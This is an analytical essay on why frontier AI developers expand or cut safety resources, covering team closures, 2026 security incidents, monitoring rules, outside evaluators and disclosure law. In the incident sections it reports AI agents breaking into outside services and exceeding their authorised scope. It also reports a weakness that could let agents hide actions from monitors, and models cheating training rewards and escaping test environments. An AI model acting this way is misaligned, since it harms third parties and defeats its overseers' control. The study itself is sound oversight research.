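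Musk has voiced alarm about AI for longer than most leaders. In 2014 he called it potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons, and in March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause training of the most powerful models for six months. He founded xAI the same month. When he introduced the company that July, he stated the frontier belief plainly, saying that he would pause advanced AI if he could, but since that was unrealistic, he would build a good version himself. xAI has not published what share of its resources goes to safety, so this belief cannot be checked against it.

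Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, became more cautious in public about AI risk. In 2017 he called people who promoted AI doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". In July 2025, announcing that Meta would pursue superintelligence, he wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about which models it released openly. Yet Meta had a Responsible AI team for part of the time he was sceptical, and it cut jobs in its AI division three months after he voiced those concerns, though the cuts may not have affected safety staff.

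Amodei's warnings also became more forceful during 2026. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) begins its timeline of the first half of the year with Amodei's 19,000-word warning essay, which came shortly before Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. In June, Amodei publicly called for governments to have the power to block model releases. On 30 November, he announced that Anthropic would delay the start of training for its next model from November to January and hold back the general release of new advanced models.

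This time the company matched its statement of concern with a change in resources. It used the delay to move technical employees to safety, security and alignment work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. He called the six-week delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Neither report states how many employees moved or whether they will stay in safety work after January. Exame noted that smaller-scale research would continue during the delay.

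The delay also complicates the case for version 3.0. Around the time of the rewrite, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Nine months later, Anthropic slowed down on its own. Both positions can hold, because a company may be able to withstand a six-week delay but not an open-ended pause. But the argument that "competitors are blazing ahead" can only justify refusing a delay of some particular length, and executives rarely specify that length.

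### When a change of mind is convenient

Suppose an executive who used to fear AI now says that safety research yields little, and halves the compute allocated to it. The executive may have changed their mind because of something they learned, or may want the chips for the company's products. Either motive would lead to the same cut, so the cut isn't evidence for one over the other.

People can reach a convenient conclusion without lying, through what psychologists call motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) argues that people tend to arrive at the conclusions they want, but only when they can build a justification that seems reasonable to them. Ambiguous evidence makes that easier, and the evidence about AI risk is very ambiguous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low.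 Nine months later, after a well-resourced trial, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

Linda Babcock and colleagues showed the effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). They gave pairs of people the same documents from a lawsuit, assigned one person to each side, and paid them for accurately predicting the judge's award. The plaintiffs predicted much larger awards than the defendants did. The gap was far smaller among people who learned which side they were on only after reading the documents, which suggests that the bias arises as people read the evidence.

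Karnofsky described a similar pressure inside Anthropic. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

Asking for a second assessment of a model's risk is sensible, but asking for one only when the news is bad biases the company toward concluding that the model is safe. Suppose a model is over a danger threshold, and each independent assessment has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing it. A company that acts on the first assessment misses the danger 20% of the time. If the company instead responds to each alarming result by asking for another assessment, up to three in all, and accepts the first reassuring one, it misses the danger 49% of the time.

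Karnofsky used this pressure as an argument for version 3.0, since staff can report risks more honestly when an alarming finding doesn't automatically stop the company. He has a point, but if-then commitments also have an advantage. They force a company to decide what it will do before it knows what it would have to give up, much as Babcock's less biased participants read the evidence before they knew their side. Removing fixed consequences took away a temptation to bend the evidence, but it has left Anthropic more exposed to the temptation to accept the evidence and then find reasons not to act on it.

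### When nobody changes their mind

Turnover can change a company's average belief about risk even if no individual changes their mind. This selection effect requires no new evidence or self-deception. If four of ten decision-makers put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% and the other six put it at 5%, the average is 15%. If three of the four worried people resign, the average among those who remain falls to 8.6%. If the company replaces them with people who put the chance at 5%, the average falls to 7.5%.

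OpenAI lost roughly half its AGI safety staff in 2024, by Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate, which could have had this effect. Selection also happens before anyone joins. People who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build tend not to start companies that build it. The heads of frontier developers are therefore likely to believe that building it does more good than abstaining, regardless of the evidence.

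Selection, motivated reasoning and honest learning should affect individual forecasts differently. Under selection, each person's estimate stays level while the membership of the group changes. If people learn from evidence, their estimates should change when it appears, and so should those of well-informed outsiders who own no shares. Under motivated reasoning, insiders would become less worried than outsiders who saw the same results, especially as the insiders' financial stakes grew. Developers could collect such forecasts from staff anonymously every year, and even a few years of them would be more informative than a chief executive's interviews.

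### Evidence that could separate them

Private documents can show that a leader says one thing in public and another in private. They are less useful for detecting motivated reasoning, because someone who has talked himself into a belief will express it in private too. Dated documents help more when they show that a belief came before the incentive. Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of scaling policies in 2023, before he worked at Anthropic. METR's introductory post already suggested that a developer might keep scaling if less cautious rivals made stopping dangerous, provided it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe. He therefore does not appear to have adopted his opposition to unilateral pauses to suit an employer. The same evidence is a weaker defense of Anthropic, which advertised the pause as the policy's most notable feature and reconsidered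 it when the company was close to having to bear the consequences.

A stated belief is more credible when stating it hurts the speaker's interests, but it can be hard to establish that it does. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Anthropic also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its S-1. Such warnings might frighten investors, but they also have a legal use and advertise how powerful the company's models are.

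The November delay is a better example, but it is also ambiguous. Amodei spoke of costly delays, yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced one, WPXI reported. The rise may have had other causes, and Amodei could not have counted on it. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the delay also came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community. It may therefore have repaired some of the company's reputation. The biological safeguards are more clearly expensive. Amodei wrote that they block enough legitimate work for biologists to joke about them, and that competitors use their own looser rules as a selling point.

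Cuts that save little or no money are the most useful evidence that leaders have sincerely changed their minds about a risk, but they attract the least attention. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its list of risk categories. The policy gives no reason, but Williams and Freund suggested that the company may now think these risks unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Keeping the categories would probably have cost little beyond some testing, so a change of belief explains the cut more naturally than a wish to save money.

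An earlier revision is harder to interpret. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided that its security standard did not need to cover sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal a model. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working under pressure from a state. Anthropic wrote in its changelog that the threats did not warrant such protection, which is a claim that the danger was small. Karnofsky later wrote that protecting against skilled employees with authorised access would have been unrealistic in the time available. These explanations can both be true, but outsiders have good reason to ask for the analysis behind the first, because Anthropic judged the safeguard unnecessary in the same month that it would have struggled to provide it.

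Outside reviewers could supply some of that check. Mowshowitz noted in October 2026 that METR had questioned the methodology of a Risk Report while agreeing that the risk was low. METR has less to gain from that conclusion than Anthropic does, so its agreement modestly supports it. However, version 3.0 of the policy requires an outside review only when Anthropic has heavily redacted the report on a highly capable model, although the company has said that it is working towards regular reviews before that requirement applies. Anthropic has also kept revising the policy, and version 3.4, reached on 8 July 2026, was the fourth revision in less than five months. Each time, the company's stated reasons can be compared with what the change would save.

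## Safety resources after the 2026 security incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic both put more time, chips and staff into safety in 2026 while they kept releasing models and preparing to sell shares. During security tests, AI agents from both companies gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and four other services in July (Fortune, 2026). The companies' responses help test whether competition and the need for revenue cause safety budgets to shrink or stall, because both pressures remained.

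### OpenAI's pauses and monitoring

After the July break-in, OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. Each kind of work resumed as it met new security requirements. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. The restrictions could also have delayed safety researchers, who need to run these models, but OpenAI moved their work to the new, more secure environments first.

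OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Six days after restarting it, the company released GPT-6 Astra. Astra came from OpenAI's largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release but did not say by how many days.

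OpenAI has kept the wider monitoring in place since the pauses ended. It had previously concentrated on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, so the new system also gives them the authority to pause work.

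Monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers. For example, a company with 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, would need about 6 more units to monitor 30 units of model activity. If the company counted those units as safety, its safety share would rise from 6% to about 11%, with no additional research into why models misbehave.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. This pause covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models and lasted until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before resuming, OpenAI had its own agents attack its defences, and it fixed the flaws they found.

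METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported in October that OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

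The two pauses totalled 25 days, or about 14% of the half-year, though they covered different work. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model to date, so a good result for one version was poor evidence of how the next would behave. OpenAI gave up a release by shelving the model, but it had GPT-6.2 on the market by early December.

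### Anthropic moved staff before July

Anthropic's largest known transfer of staff, which moved about 150 product engineers, began before the July incidents and was not a response to them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the start of the effort to early April. Gizmodo noted that this was around the time Anthropic said it would not release its Mythos model publicly because of its hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) described the transfer alongside training pauses that did follow the incidents.

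Anthropic assigned the engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It also moved some researchers from training new models to safeguards and security, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, they did about as much work as a permanent team of 38 would do in a year.

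Also in April, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules that models train on) for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated the flagged ones only after repairs.

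After July, Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and stopped using its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. By 31 August, the evaluations and most of the training had resumed. The pause temporarily reduced a safety resource, outside testers' time with the models. It was sensible because the harm had occurred during such tests, but a count of testing days alone would show it as a cut.

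Anthropic also delayed the initial training of a new model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft, The Indian Express (2026) reported, citing the company's October prospectus. When Anthropic announced another training delay in November, it again moved technical staff to safety and security work.

### What lasted

The table sorts the main responses by the resource they affected.

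| Resource | Response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Time | OpenAI's two-week pause and hold on its largest run | Ended by 28 August |
| Time | OpenAI's September pause | Ended on 1 October |
| Time | Anthropic's pause in higher-risk training | Mostly ended by 31 August |
| Staff | Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers | Most teams had met the criteria for returning by early summer |
| Compute | OpenAI's wider monitoring | Continuing requirement |
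| Authority | OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Applied to one model |
| Authority | OpenAI's rule on pausing after unresolved alerts | Continuing requirement |

The extra time and staff were mostly temporary, but the monitoring and the rule about alerts were meant to last. A temporary increase can still have a lasting effect. Once engineers have blocked a route out of a test environment, the company can move some of them to other work. Research into controlling future models needs researchers to stay, because each new generation brings new problems.

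OpenAI has continued its security work in bursts, and on 2 November it announced plans for another "security sprint" with an outside firm, Cathedral. It may also make a more permanent change to who can stop a training run. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It was still working on a framework to put this into practice. The requirement would matter most if somebody outside the training team could reject the documentation.

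### Security work and safety research

Security staff count as a safety resource when they reduce harm from the company's models. An engineer who stops an agent from leaving its test environment clearly qualifies. So does one who prevents criminals from stealing a model and removing its safeguards, although that engineer is also protecting a valuable trade secret. Reliability engineers who keep Claude available to customers generally do not qualify. Anthropic gave a single total of 150 engineers for security, reliability and privacy, so the number who worked on safety could be much lower.

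Even the engineers who qualify were not necessarily doing safety research. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it wrote that containment and monitoring can catch dangerous actions but don't address why a model takes them. It investigated that question by deliberately training a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or that reviewers had found open to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment and attacked outside systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree.

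That result supports spending more on checking training environments, though Anthropic cautioned that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment. Commercial pressure is less of a threat to these checks, because broken tasks waste compute and a model that has learned to cheat is a worse product.

A useful staff record would separately count the people working on containment, protection against theft, and research into models' behaviour. If a developer moved ten alignment researchers into security for three months, its total safety staff would stay the same, but it would do less research into misalignment.

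### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team employee-level access. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also named SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, and mentioned early discussions with Hugging Face.

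METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic may require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks they go too far. These terms don't let METR stop a training run or a release, so its influence depends on what it publishes and whether anyone with authority acts on it.

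Anthropic can withhold details of a model's architecture, or internal design, from evaluators. It fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other developers, but says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify it. This exception matters because a model's design can affect how much of its reasoning people can read, and monitoring often relies on that reasoning.

Security practitioners quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* disagreed about how much the arrangement would achieve. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it exactly the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs considered it better than nothing but argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", because reading internal documents would take most of their time.

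METR's team of six is large enough for some tasks but not others. Anthropic's monitoring refers about 50 cases to human reviewers every week. If each took two hours to recheck, they would fill about two-fifths of the team's working week. Six people could do that, or check whether the company's compute figures were accurate, but they could not follow every project at a company with 5,300 employees.

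METR has money to expand. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. That is about a fifth of the rough estimate of Anthropic's spending on safety compute over half a year, although METR may spend the money over a longer period and on work covering many developers.

OpenAI has also promised to bring in outside assessors. On 9 October it said it was finalising contracts with them and would announce details in the coming weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026).

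### Why the resources rose

Anthropic's new beliefs about what its models could do explain its April transfers better than the July incidents do. Anthropic said it had concluded that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, because Mythos was worth stealing and it was using many more autonomous agents. This is the company's own explanation, but it fits the order of events. Anthropic had already undone three days of Mythos training in February after seeing signs of cheating.

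OpenAI attributed its August measures to both the Hugging Face break-in and preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the highest cyber-risk level in its safety framework. The company had already promised in that framework to halt development of any model that reached this level. That promise may have led it to increase safety resources once the evidence came in, even if its leaders had not become more worried about AI in general.

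Fear of regulators probably contributed, though the dates make it hard to say how much. The Indian Express reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, sent Anthropic a formal demand for information in October, too late to have prompted the summer pauses. But Axios reported that the agency's wider inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had voluntarily told the White House that it would delay Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), so it was paying attention to the government's reaction. Lawsuits were another plausible worry, since by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might have had grounds to complain.

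Dario Amodei promised on 12 September that Anthropic would embed outside auditors or evaluators. On 29 September, Anthropic and other companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, in which they pledged to use outside auditors or evaluators. The accord came too late to explain Anthropic's original promise, but it may have made the promise harder to abandon.

There is less evidence that customers demanded the changes. OpenAI's revenue grew in the quarter of the break-in, and some safeguards inconvenience customers. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said it expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that its monitors might stop legitimate work. Large customers may still have pressed privately for better security.

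Enforcing safety rules can directly reduce a developer's revenue. The Indian Express reported Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. On revenue of $33 billion over that period, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Not all of those customers were dangerous, but stricter enforcement would still have removed some paying customers.

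Employees also had some influence. By the end of August, many of Anthropic's employees and some of its senior leaders had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which called for greater coordination across the industry on the speed of AI development. The letter did not directly demand the pauses that Anthropic made alone, but it showed managers that a slowdown would have support inside the company.

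At OpenAI, relations between management and some safety staff were worse. The company fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, on 1 October, the day it resumed training. OpenAI suspected them of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers deny breaking any rules and have accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

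In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three also warned that the company's statements about the firings had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety. If they are right, employees will put less pressure on OpenAI, whatever the reason for the dismissals. Outside assessors could also learn less, because they depend on staff being willing to talk.

### What happened to competition and revenue

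Both companies raised safety resources despite competition and financial pressure. OpenAI held back a model while it was trying to overtake Anthropic in sales to businesses, and Anthropic brought in METR 11 days before publishing its prospectus. OpenAI acted shortly after losing several safety leaders, and in the same months as the disputed Preparedness reorganisation, so a serious incident can lead a company to raise safety resources even after it has lost some of its advocates for safety.

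Competition could still have been holding safety back despite the increases. In the allocation model, leaders would have to raise the weight on safety from 6 to about 13 to double its share from 6% to 12%. If rivalry had also raised the weight on capability by half, they would need a safety weight of about 19. OpenAI might have paused for longer if it had faced weaker rivals.

The incidents also hit both companies within weeks of each other, so each stood to lose less ground by pausing while its main rival repaired the same kind of fault. OpenAI announced its training pause 13 days before Anthropic disclosed one, so it was not simply matching a public move. But it had known since 30 July that Anthropic's models had also caused incidents, and it had reason to expect that Anthropic would be busy too.

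Security failures also threaten a company's own interests in unusually obvious ways. They have identifiable victims, attract investigators and can expose the developer's secrets. A company that reacts quickly to them may still neglect a danger that has not yet harmed anyone, such as losing control of much more capable systems, the problem Superalignment studied.

The increases in safety resources may not last. When OpenAI first paused training, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) doubted that the effort would survive market pressure. Two months after training resumed, Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that revenue would be the company's guiding measure.

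A better test would compare these two companies with a frontier developer that used similar agents but had no incident of its own. If that developer also increased its safety resources, new beliefs or fear of regulators would be more likely explanations than direct damage from an incident. If it used the time to catch up, the next developer to consider pausing would have more reason to fear its rivals.

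## Which causes can be seen from outside in advance

Each of the five causes has at least one leading indicator, a publicly visible sign that tends to appear before a cut. All of these indicators also give false alarms, where the sign appears but no known cut follows. The lead times and false alarms in the table are rough because they come from a small number of episodes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google between 2023 and 2026.

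| Cause | Leading indicator | Where it appears | Lead time | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | A rival launches a major model | Company announcements | Days or weeks | Nearly all, because launches are so frequent |
| Revenue and fundraising | A developer files for a listing | Securities filings, press reports | One to two months at OpenAI in 2026 | At least one of two: Anthropic also filed in June 2026, and no known cut followed |
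| Departures | A safety leader resigns or changes jobs | Social media, press reports | None to a few weeks | Five or six of nine changes at OpenAI |
| Corporate structure | A new charter, board or class of shares | Attorneys general, securities filings | Three months to a year | Too few cases to say; a Google DeepMind safety team grew after the 2023 merger |
| Beliefs about risk | A developer weakens its safety framework | Developers' websites | Months, if a cut follows at all | Common: Anthropic moved staff into security weeks after its February 2026 rewrite |

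A rival's launch gives almost no warning that a developer will rush its safety tests. If four rivals each release a major model every three months, there are 16 launches a year. If the developer rushes two sets of tests that year, at least 14 of those launches are false alarms. A developer's lead changes more slowly, and someone who follows public test scores can watch it shrink over several months. In the racing model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the lead also determines safety when every team knows the others' capability.

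Companies preparing to sell shares openly describe the pressure on safety work. In a draft prospectus that reporters saw in September 2026, Anthropic wrote that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic also called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive. In the public version, CBS News found a warning that new models might develop too quickly for Anthropic to evaluate and safeguard them. These statements accurately describe how competition and revenue could limit safety work, but Anthropic will probably repeat them in every later filing, so they don't help predict when a cut will come.

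Figures that change between filings are more useful. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers without long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). If one of them left, outsiders would have a sign of financial pressure with a known date.

A resignation points to a particular team, but it usually comes too late to serve as a warning, as it did at Superalignment and AGI Readiness. Ilya Sutskever's absence from work would have been a better sign than his resignation because it began six months earlier. Outsiders can sometimes notice that a safety leader has stopped publishing or speaking for the company, but this can happen for many innocent reasons.

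It is easier to predict that a developer will cut its safety budget than to predict when. A planned stock market listing, a new share structure or a weaker safety framework can make a cut more likely for a year or more without indicating when in that period it will happen. A resignation is a better guide to timing, but often the cut is already happening by then.

A few sources of pressure can be dated in advance. Most of Anthropic's existing shareholders may have to wait until about mid-May 2027 to sell the bulk of their shares, and employees who can then afford to leave may do so. A researcher could check for departures by recording who leads each safety team in April and again in August.

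### What was public before each episode

The table compares what outsiders could have known three to six months before six episodes with what they learned only from insiders.

| Episode | Public three to six months earlier | Known only through insiders or leaks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI closes Superalignment, May 2024 | The board fires and rehires Sam Altman | Managers' refusals of compute |
| OpenAI closes AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Superalignment's closure; a new head of Preparedness | The economists' earlier move out of the team |
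| Reports of shorter testing at OpenAI, April 2025 | AGI Readiness's closure | How many days testers had |
| Anthropic drops its pause promise, February 2026 | Nothing new, but two earlier revisions had loosened the policy | Little, since Anthropic published the change and its reasons |
| OpenAI closes Mission Alignment, early 2026 | OpenAI's recapitalisation | The closure itself |
| OpenAI puts safety under research and reportedly disbands Preparedness, July 2026 | Mission Alignment's closure; job advertisements; a new head of Preparedness | Altman's decision to give up direct oversight of safety; the reported disbanding |

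Anthropic's decision to drop its promise was the easiest change to foresee. In October 2024, 16 months earlier, the company had widened the exception that let it keep scaling when a careless rival was ahead. Anyone could have seen this by comparing two public documents.

The OpenAI closures were harder to foresee because none of the public signs pointed to the team that closed, and the leaks appeared only afterwards. Kahn's account of the refused compute was published after Superalignment had ended. Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment "in recent weeks", and the Financial Times published its account of Preparedness about two and a half weeks after the reported change.

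A careful reader could have spotted the missing misuse tests up to ten weeks before the Financial Times reported on them, because OpenAI published its safety report for o3-mini at the end of January 2025.

One simple rule is that a developer that closes a safety team will close another within a year. At OpenAI, this held after Superalignment closed in May 2024, since AGI Readiness closed five months later. It failed after AGI Readiness closed, because the next team to close, Mission Alignment, lasted until early 2026. Accounts of Preparedness conflict, so it is unclear whether the rule held the third time.

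Job advertisements show how easily hindsight can make an indicator look good. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) classifies the roles that developers were advertising in early March 2026. Research made up 7% of open roles at OpenAI, compared with 12% at Anthropic. Someone using that figure as an indicator would have worried more about OpenAI, which reorganised its safety teams four months later.

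The same data also support the opposite prediction. Sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. A forecaster who treated growth in sales hiring as the warning sign would have worried more about Anthropic, which began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work the following month. Denain and Hutcheson did not count safety roles separately, so neither figure measures safety hiring directly. To test the indicator fairly, a forecaster would have to choose one of the two figures now and apply it to future cuts.

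Reassuring signs can mislead too. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to lead Preparedness, which looked like an investment in the team, but he had stopped leading it by August. In July, Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reported that Anthropic was advertising for specialists to prevent catastrophic misuse of its models, at salaries in the mid- to upper-$200,000s. Anthropic put more resources into safety that year, so in this case the advertisements were an accurate sign.

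### How often safety teams close

A forecaster needs to know how often safety teams close anyway before giving weight to any warning sign. Three OpenAI teams have usable dates. Superalignment lasted about 10 months and Mission Alignment about 17. Preparedness lasted about 33 months if it ended in July 2026, counting from the October 2023 start date given in Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026). Together, the three lifetimes add up to about 60 team-months.

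If the risk of closure is the same every month, the best estimate of it is the number of endings divided by the number of team-months. The chance that a team closes within a year is then

1 − e^(−12 × endings / team-months).

Three closures in 60 team-months give a monthly rate of 5%, or a 45% chance that a team closes within a year. If OpenAI is right that Preparedness still exists, there were only two closures and the chance is about 33%. Including the four more months that Preparedness would then have survived by the end of November 2026 lowers it to 31%.

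These estimates are far too high because the three teams were sampled only for having closed or reportedly closed. Even if 97 other safety teams were still running, a sample of these three would give 45%.

A fairer calculation includes teams that survived. OpenAI's Safety Systems team and Anthropic's interpretability and red-teaming teams all existed by the end of 2023, and none has been reported closed, so each adds 35 months through November 2026. Google DeepMind's AGI safety team adds 20 months, from the start of 2023 to August 2024, when its members described its growth. The four teams together add 125 team-months.

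| Teams counted | Team-months | Endings | Chance of closing within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three OpenAI teams | 60 | 3 | 45% |
| The same, if Preparedness survives | 60 | 2 | 33% |
| With four surviving teams | 185 | 3 | 18% |
| The same, if Preparedness survives | 185 | 2 | 12% |

The lower figures are more realistic, but they could be somewhat too low. The count omits AGI Readiness and Meta's Responsible AI team, two teams that closed but whose starting dates are less clear. If each had lasted two years, adding them would raise the 18% to 23%. A team can also close without anyone reporting it. Mission Alignment's closure might have gone unreported if nobody had spoken to Platformer.

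Starting with every team that existed on a fixed date avoids choosing teams by how they ended. Of the six teams mentioned here that existed at the end of 2023, only Superalignment (17%) closed during 2024. The list would be more reliable if it had been written in 2023, because a list compiled later will leave out teams that people have forgotten.

All three endings were at OpenAI, whose four teams in the count account for 95 team-months. At that rate, an OpenAI team has a 32% chance of closing within a year. The Anthropic and Google DeepMind teams account for 90 team-months and had no endings. If they had closed at a rate of two per 60 team-months, the chance of seeing no endings would have been 5%. This suggests that OpenAI closes safety teams more often, although a team at any of these companies could lose most of its staff and keep its name.

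Three closures in 185 team-months put the average monthly risk of closure at about 1.6%. A common sign can raise that risk only slightly. If at least one rival launches in about 74% of months, the risk in a launch month would be only 2.2% even if every closure happened in one. A sign that appeared in only 5% of months but came before half of all closures would raise the risk to about 16%. None of the indicators in the first table has a record that good.

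### Disclosures that would give more warning

The most useful new disclosures would be how much compute goes to safety work under a fixed definition, how many staff work in each function, and how many days each release is tested. Each would reveal a kind of cut that the others would not.

The number of days spent testing each model would be the easiest figure to publish. A developer already knows the dates and can report them without deciding which research projects count as safety work. If OpenAI had published this figure for every model since GPT-4, outsiders could have seen the testing period shrink release by release, instead of learning about it from eight people who spoke to a newspaper. A company could inflate the figure by starting a trivial test early, so the record should list each test separately.

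If companies published headcount by function, outsiders could see a team losing people before it closed. The fall in OpenAI's AGI safety staff from about 30 to 16 is known publicly only from one former employee's estimate. Published headcounts should measure working time instead of job titles. Companies would also need to report small groups separately, since rounding to the nearest 1% of staff would have hidden all seven members of Mission Alignment.

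Safety compute would be the best indicator of long-term research, though it is the hardest of the three to measure. A consistent definition matters more than a perfect one. If a company's definition leaves out half of its safety work, a fall from 6% to 3% is still a warning, unless researchers have moved to projects that the definition excludes. Companies could use the boundary that Westover and Sheffield designed to resist relabelling.

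A company-wide share might still not reveal a dispute over one team's chips. A company that makes a specific pledge should also report how much it has delivered. If OpenAI had done so within a month of the end of each quarter, the first report on Superalignment's compute would have appeared in late October 2023, about six and a half months before the team closed, and the second in late January 2024. One of Kahn's sources said the team was short of compute from the beginning, so even the first report might have shown a problem.

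Outside estimates can help check a developer's total compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* describes a tool that estimates all the compute five developers use for research, training and serving models. If one of them reported the share of its total compute that went to safety, outsiders could use the tool to estimate the amount and see whether it had fallen or only failed to keep up with the company's growth.

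Some evidence will stay confidential even if outside evaluators can see it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely state their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions, and it published a table of important evidence it could and could not discuss.

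Anthropic's reason applies less strongly to a safety share, because a rival could learn little from it about how to build a better model. Anthropic has also already published such a share. Evaluators could check the detailed compute logs in private and publish only the totals, with an estimate of the error.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, is the most useful current law for tracking changes in policy. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A developer is large if it uses more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and has annual revenue above $500 million, counting its affiliates. The framework must explain how the company assesses catastrophic risk, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased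 models and governs all this internally.

If the developer makes a material change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. Outsiders therefore no longer depend on the developer's goodwill to learn of important changes. But the developer decides whether a change is material, and it can publish the new version after the change has taken effect.

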